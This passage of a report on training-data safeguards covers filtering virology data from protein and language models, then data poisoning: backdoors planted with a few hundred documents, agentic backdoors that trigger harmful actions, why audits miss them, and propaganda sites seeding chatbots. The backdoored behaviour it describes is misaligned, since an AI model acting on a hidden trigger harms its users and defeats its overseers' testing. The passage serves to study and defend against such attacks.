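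Maiwald and colleagues also varied how much data they removed. The broadest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives, 4.8% of the data, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11%. In models with 650 million parameters, the broad filter removed about 42 times as many proteins but did only about 1.6 times as much damage. Narrow filters mostly affected the families of viruses they removed. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by removing a small share of the data, provided it removed the right proteins.

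Most of the largest model's average loss in predictive performance came from a single family of viruses, the one that the unfiltered models predicted best. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance may account for some of the differences between sizes. It is also unknown how much, if at all, a worse prediction score reduces danger.

### More durable than the alternatives and still cheap to undo

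Maiwald and colleagues compared the cost of undoing filtering with what an attacker could afford. They found that at most about 80 dollars' worth of computing could restore what filtering had removed, even in the largest model. This is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, which reports that filtering is the most durable safeguard yet tested on an open language model, because O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with other safeguards.

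Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* cost about 50 dollars in computing, and that undoing the filter would cost less than 100. At the same prices, undoing a post-training safeguard that fails after 300 steps instead of 10,000 would cost roughly 50 × 300 / 10,000, or 1.50 dollars. The filter is then more than 30 times as expensive to undo as the safeguard, but almost anyone could still afford to undo it. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't many in absolute terms, since a person who can manage a hundred can probably manage thousands.

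Besides computing power, an attacker needs the knowledge that the developer left out, in a form that a model can learn from, and enough skill to use it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the research documents and questions behind their test cost more than 200,000 dollars to produce, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. The material is much easier to get for protein models, because most of the missing sequences are in public databases, although the 80 dollars doesn't include the cost of finding the data.

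So a filter protects best where the missing data are hard to get. That is a reason to control access to some biological data as well. Maiwald and colleagues think their results favour such controls, because their models needed data from a particular family of viruses to predict that family well. *The time window before biological AI spreads* draws a different lesson from Evo 2. If leaving data out weakens a model, private or state-held data could strengthen one in ways that outsiders can't easily assess.

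Filtering may protect larger models better. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the computing needed to undo the filter rose three- to sixfold. If it rose sixfold again with each further fivefold increase in size, the cost of undoing the filter would grow from about 80 dollars for a protein model with 3 billion parameters to about 2,900 dollars for one with 75 billion. That might put off a curious amateur but not an organised group.

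### What medicine and defence would lose

People who develop vaccines, treat infections or watch for outbreaks need some of the knowledge about pathogens that a filter removes, and they vastly outnumber people who want to cause an epidemic. If the only goal were to reduce average error on real requests, nearly every developer should keep the data. The reason to remove it is how bad the worst outcome could be.

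EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), a white paper from a consortium of engineering biologists, calls for safeguards proportionate to the risk, because these tools could contribute to vaccines, farming and precision medicine. Protein designers surveyed by Rosetta Commons (2025) were divided over safeguards, including limits on training data. Rosetta Commons told NIST that it expected no consensus on which safeguard was best.

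How much a model loses depends on how precise the filter is. Maiwald's protein models lost ability only on viral proteins, as far as the researchers could measure. That loss still matters, because people designing vaccines work on those proteins. The loss is harder to see with text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so many documents could change a model in ways that standard tests miss. A filter may also remove more text by some groups than by others. The filters for images and bad language had this kind of bias, but none of these studies checked for it.

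Filtering is easy to undo with the right data and skills, so some specialists lose less from it. A vaccine laboratory already has the relevant data and probably employs people who can train a model, so it could add the missing knowledge to an open model. A village doctor or a health ministry with few programmers could not. Attackers differ in the same way, so filtering mainly holds back those without expertise and does little against a well-equipped laboratory.

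The balance is different for a model that its developer keeps private, because other safeguards are available. An Anthropic employee who works on misuse has since explained why the company decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the most specific material had a fairly small effect, and removing enough to matter would probably have taken out a broad range of chemistry and biology that scientists need. The company preferred classifiers that screen requests, since it can update them when someone finds a way around them. The explanation included no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly Anthropic tested broader filters. The reasoning is plausible for Claude, but it doesn't help the developer of an open model, whose users can switch such classifiers off.

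### Information supplied at the time of use

A filtered model can still use information that it reads after training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a scientific abstract that contained the answer to a question, the models did well. Many assistants now search the web, so they can find facts that were missing from their training data.

Circuit breaking helped because it often kept models from using dangerous biological information even when they were given it. Filtering and circuit breaking together resisted more kinds of attack than either did alone, though no combination resisted every attack the researchers tried.

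How serious this weakness is depends on what the model adds to the search. Besides finding a difficult paper, a capable assistant can explain it, combine it with others and answer follow-up questions, and novices most need help understanding what they find. O'Brien and colleagues therefore seem too reassuring when they argue that the model adds little if a person could easily find the dangerous information without it. However, a model that has to look everything up produces more searches and reasoning for the developer's classifiers to examine. Rathi and Radford point out this advantage, which again exists only where the developer runs the model.

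A company could use this weakness by leaving dangerous knowledge out of its model and storing it in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for approved scientists.

### A restricted and a full version of the same model

If only some users should have the knowledge, a developer could train two models. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for the public and a full one for trusted users. The developer could make the full model by training the filtered one further on the omitted material, instead of starting again. But it would still have to run two large models, and more if virologists and security researchers are to get different versions.

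Shilov and colleagues tried to get both from one training run by reserving a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. When the model reads a document labelled biology, only the reserved parameters change. When it reads a document labelled safe, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Unlabelled documents can change both sets of parameters. Setting the reserved parameters to zero after training removes most of what they held.

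Labelling mistakes do less harm with this method than with a filter. If a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it. With this method, the reserved part already handles biology, so it tends to absorb much of what the missed article teaches. In a small model trained on English Wikipedia, the method removed more biology than filtering did for the same performance on other subjects. Undoing the removal took as much text as it did with the stricter of two filters, and seven times as much as with an unlearning method. The method needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

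Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They added four small modules to a model with 800 million parameters, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module but trains the shared part of the network only some of the time. The developer can then switch on any combination of modules, so a virologist's version would include virology but not cybersecurity.

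Switching a module off had about the same effect as never having trained on its subject. Providing five versions of a model this way took a fifth of the computing needed to train five filtered models. In further experiments with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between models with and without a module widened as the models grew, as it had with ordinary filtering.

These methods greatly weaken the objection that filtering deprives scientists of useful models, at least for companies that control access. The developer must still decide whom to trust, and a thief who copied the full model would get the dangerous knowledge too. For an open release, the developer has to delete the module before publishing, which leaves scientists who rely on the published version no better off than with a filter. The largest model built with these methods is also far smaller than the leading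 commercial ones.

### What developers disclose about their own filters

Some form of filtering is now common. Shilov and colleagues list OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the companies that filter pretraining data, and Rathi and Radford add Google DeepMind. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that, in statements available in 2025, none of the developers gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, by what method or how well it had worked.

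More recent documents, such as Anthropic's public summary for Claude Opus 5, give little more detail. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual material and sensitive personal information from the data for a new language model. It mentions no filter for dangerous biology, though the developers plan to add detection of individual harms. They relied on post-training for most of the model's safety.

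An attacker could use an exact list of the removed documents as a reading list, so O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs as a precaution. But they published their code and models, and reported the share of documents removed, the compute used for filtering, and the test results with and without the filter.

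## Documents planted to corrupt a model

Some developers filter dangerous biology out of training data so that a model won't learn it. In data poisoning, an outsider plants examples in the data to influence what the model learns. One possible aim is to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a signal the attacker has chosen, such as an unusual phrase. Without the signal the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

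### A fixed number instead of a share

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) measured attacks by percentage and found that one kind survived post-training even when planted text made up only 0.001% of the tokens. If attackers need a fixed percentage, larger models should be safer, because they train on more data and an attacker would have to plant more text.

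*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) presents evidence against this assumption. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, which were meant to create a harmless backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a particular phrase.

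Planting 250 documents was enough to corrupt models of every size tested, although the largest were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Planting 100 was not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter models. To reach 0.1%, an attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

A likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. Developers rely on the same ability when they add a few examples of a rare dialect or a gas leak to the training data.

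The researchers also tested whether further training on clean text would remove a backdoor. They used a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and a backdoor that triggered another harmless behaviour, switching from English to German. The behaviour faded slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps. How fast it faded depended on how the planted examples had been spread through the earlier training, but the researchers had only three cases to compare, so they drew no general rule. They did not repeat this test on the models with 250 planted documents.

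### Why a well-matched dataset can still be compromised

Suppose a training set has a billion documents, of which 250 are planted. An auditor who checks 100,000 documents at random should expect to find

100,000 × 250 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.025

of them. About 39 such audits in 40 would find none. For a 95% chance of drawing even one, the auditor would have to check about 12 million documents, and would still have to recognise the planted one.

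Comparing the dataset with its target would not reveal the planted documents, because they can change the share of any topic, language or group by at most 0.000025 percentage points. Tests on real requests will also miss the backdoor unless some of those requests contain the signal. Coverage checks have a similar weakness, because developers can only count the kinds of case they have thought of.

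Percentages are still useful for measuring other kinds of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that a model's general quality falls further as the share of corrupted text grows. A rule like China's 5% limit per source can therefore reduce general damage. But a source with 10,000 documents could contain all 250 planted ones, and they would make up only 2.5% of it, half the limit.

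### What the 2025 study did not test

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data, so they did not test whether planted web pages would get past a developer's filters. They planted only simple, harmless behaviours in pretraining and tested no model above 13 billion parameters. Olmo 3's pretraining data are more than 20 times as large as the biggest dataset in the study. The researchers tried simplified post-training, which almost eliminated the switch to German, but did not test a realistic version.

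Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied filters and post-training with smaller models in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They simulated planted text and ran it through the filters used for Olmo 3. Only about 5.5% of the pages that reached the filters passed. They also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. When this text made up 0.1% of the tokens, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. The difference fell to 2.6 points after post-training on clean examples. Larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones.

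Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) found the opposite trend for a backdoor that made an AI agent take a harmful action. They planted it in pretraining, then post-trained the models on clean data. The table shows how often the finished agent took the harmful action at least once in 32 tries when the signal was present.

| Parameters | Prompts that led to the harmful action |
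|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% |

On standard tests after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%, so the scores did not reveal the backdoor. Poisoned data made up 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens, or 100 million tokens, far more than in the 2025 study. But the largest model still occasionally took the harmful action when the share was only 0.0005%. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 2025 study's 250 documents.

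The two results may differ because a preference for one company affects ordinary answers, so clean examples can correct it, whereas a backdoor stays inactive during clean training. This can't be the whole explanation, because the switch to German was also a backdoor and it faded. The experiments also don't show what would happen in the largest commercial models.

### Looking for a backdoor

Anthropic argues that defenders have some advantage, because the attacker has to commit to the planted documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. This advantage is smaller for someone who downloads an open-weight model and never sees its training data. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides poisoned models for testing detection methods when the auditor has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model for comparison.

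Detection still misses many cases. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method for identifying which task an attacker has corrupted. The method identified the right task in 53 to 56 of 108 poisoned models, depending on the run, and wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. With the smallest of the three amounts of planted data, it succeeded in only 11 or 12 of 36 models. Attacks that plant less data are therefore harder to detect, though the planted behaviour may also be weaker.

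Checking a dataset on its own can also be misleading. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 planted examples that contained no German but were meant to make it answer in German. The examples had no effect by themselves. After the researchers mixed in 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the signal was present and never when it was absent.

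The proposed explanation is that the clean examples provide a contrast. If every example contains the signal, the model is unlikely to learn to connect the signal with the behaviour. A developer could therefore test a supplier's data on its own, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing that data with clean data. Testing a model trained on the whole mix is safer. Adding more representative data does not necessarily dilute the planted examples.

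### Defences and what they cost in breadth

People cannot read a billion documents, so many defences rely on each document's source and date. These defences also change what the training set contains.

The defence that changes the training data least is to record each document's website, date and route into the dataset, which removes nothing by itself. If a site later turns out to be untrustworthy, the developer can find everything that came from it and, if necessary, retrain without it. Using the records to exclude documents in advance changes the data more. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or separating visitors' comments from the rest of the page. But people often use forums and comments to write in dialect, ask practical questions or describe an illness. With less of this text, the training set would lean towards edited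 prose and probably resemble users' requests less.

A stricter defense is to accept only trusted sources. Wikipedia has many volunteers who look for bad edits, but it supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's data. A developer who insisted on that much checking would lose most of the web, including nearly everything by people without an established publisher.

A limit on the number of documents per source prevents any one source from dominating the training data, as OpenAI's cap of 200 prompts per customer did for InstructGPT. But the limit would have to be very low to keep out 250 planted documents. A limit of 100 would exclude 99.99% of the articles from a newspaper with a million, yet a network of 190 small sites could still contribute 19,000 documents.

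Removing duplicates usually reduces breadth less, because one copy stays in the dataset. It works best against sites that republish the same articles. It made no difference in Graf and colleagues' test, where the planted text was on many different pages.

Developers can also delay using recently edited pages, which gives editors and moderators time to undo any tampering. Graf and colleagues propose comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. However, the model learns less about recent events if developers wait, and waiting doesn't help with pages that nobody checks.

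These drawbacks are likely to be greatest for small languages, where developers have the fewest documents to spare. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker could more easily fill a large part of the web text in such a language, so developers also have the most reason to be strict about which of its documents they accept.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages, is a much less subtle form of manipulation than a backdoor. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model designed to represent languages more equally, puts the network at more than 190 sites and 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin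 influencers and produce no original content. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers.

The network would have to change ordinary answers to succeed, so its share of the available text on a topic probably matters more than a backdoor attacker's share would. If none were filtered out, its 3.6 million articles would make up 0.36% of a training set of a billion documents. On an obscure topic, they could make up nearly all the available text.

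In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this figure, criticising NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to label it as disinformation. The study tested four chatbots in April 2025 with 13 questions based on Kremlin claims, repeating each question several times.

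Two later studies reached very different figures. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a test of five models on 6,000 questions drawn from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (GDI, 2026) covers only topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and that mainstream media hardly mention.

| Study | Answers examined | Share that repeated the claims |
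|---|---|---|
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 416 | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% |
| GDI | 256 | About 70% |

The choice of questions probably explains most of the difference. Even in the 2025 test, nearly all the links to Pravda sites came from narrow questions on which reliable sources had published little, a gap researchers call a *data void*. GDI also counted answers that repeated a claim with a warning. Mistral Large presented the claim as true in 48% of its answers that repeated one, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28%. A typical user is therefore unlikely to see this propaganda often, but someone who asks about an obscure village on the front line may well see it.

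This is weak evidence about training data, because many of the chatbots searched the web while answering and could have taken the claims from pages they found. Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2 shows that propaganda in pretraining can change a model's tone, but not that the Pravda network has done so.

TildeOpen's developers excluded the network from their training data, along with other websites under European Union sanctions. Excluding known propaganda sites makes the data only slightly less broad, but it misses sites that nobody has identified and doesn't supply the missing facts. When GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's web searches, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 to 1 out of 34. About as many answers agreed with the claim as before, though the test was too small to rule out a benefit.

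Adding reliable reporting on neglected topics would improve both coverage and security, because propaganda has less influence on a subject when a model has other sources to learn from. Adding more good text does not give the same assurance against a backdoor.

### Feedback from users

Attackers can manipulate a model more directly if it learns from users' ratings, as GPT-4o did, because an attacker can be a user too. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) altered datasets of preferred and rejected answers. Planted examples equal to 1% to 5% of the original data were enough to make a model mention a chosen subject favourably or unfavourably. Such attacks generally assume that the attacker controls both the question and the answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) dropped that assumption and found that ordinary users who could only give feedback on a model's existing answers could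 make it spread false information to everyone with a small amount of malicious feedback.

A developer could limit how many ratings each account contributes. This takes little effort and brings the data closer to counting people equally, but it won't stop someone who controls many accounts. Ignoring ratings from new accounts makes such an attack harder, but it also excludes recent adopters, whose needs may differ from those of established users. Developers can also have experts check highly rated answers before training on them. This works better for factual questions than for matters of taste, where an unusual rating may come from an attacker or from a user whose preferences are not yet represented in the training data.
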